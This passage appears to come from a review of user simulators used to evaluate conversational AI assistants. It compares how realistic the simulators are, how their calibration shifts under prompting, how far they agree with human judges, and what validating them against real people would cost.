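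CoShop is more realistic about what a shopper can say, but it still relies on a fixed record. The right product is one that a real person bought, watched or read, and only preferences that match it come up in the conversation. A good explanation might lead a real shopper to want something else, and CoShop would count that as a failure.

In *AcCoRD*, users form some preferences only when the agent mentions something relevant. They also have preferences that no available product can meet, for which they have a fallback. Agents struggled most with these two kinds, and the best model satisfied every preference less than 30% of the time. However, some of the preferences that users form during the conversation are artificial, such as one shopper's wish for protein powder in a pack of exactly 19 servings.

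### Making simulated users more like people

Telling a simulator to act more like a person can make it less realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to limit its politeness, which reduced the calibration error for AAVE speakers by 4.9 points but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and home city raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6.

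Measurements of real behaviour are a better starting point for building simulators. In the Ask2Decide study, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected the agent, compared with 7% of an uncalibrated simulator's replies. Designers can aim for a rate close to the human one. *JumpStarter* (2024) estimated how often people accept, revise and save an assistant's drafts from 16 recorded sessions, then had its simulator follow those rates. But matching overall rates doesn't ensure that a simulator leaves out the same details as a person would, or for the same reasons.

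*TellOnce* (2026) compared a simulator's corrections of a coding agent with those of five AI researchers at 790 points in their work. The simulator was good at deciding when to correct the agent (F1 of 0.906), but it identified the preference behind the correction only 66.8% of the time. The simulator is therefore more reliable for testing whether an agent responds to corrections than for testing whether it learns a particular person's preferences.

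A simulated user's high agreement with people can also be misleading. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a simulated user and human judges agreed on whether the assistant's last answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations (81%). But the human verdict was "satisfied" in 74 of them, so marking every answer satisfactory would have produced 83% agreement. The simulated user rejected 18 answers, and the human judges rejected only 8 of those.

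Benchmarks are often used to rank assistants, and these findings don't settle whether simulators rank them correctly. A simulator that raised every assistant's score by ten points would still put them in the right order. Both τ-bench studies paired people with only one agent, so neither could test this. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

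Such a check need not be very expensive. Seshadri and colleagues allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations, or about ten minutes each. At that rate, three conversations for each of τ-bench's 165 tasks would take about 80 hours per agent. At the $20 an hour that *KnowSim* (2026) paid participants, this would cost about $1,650, plus recruitment and quality checks.

Simulators are easier to justify in training, which can require many thousands of conversations. Some methods, such as *CLEAT*'s, also need to replay a conversation from the same point, which real users can't do properly because they remember what happened the first time.
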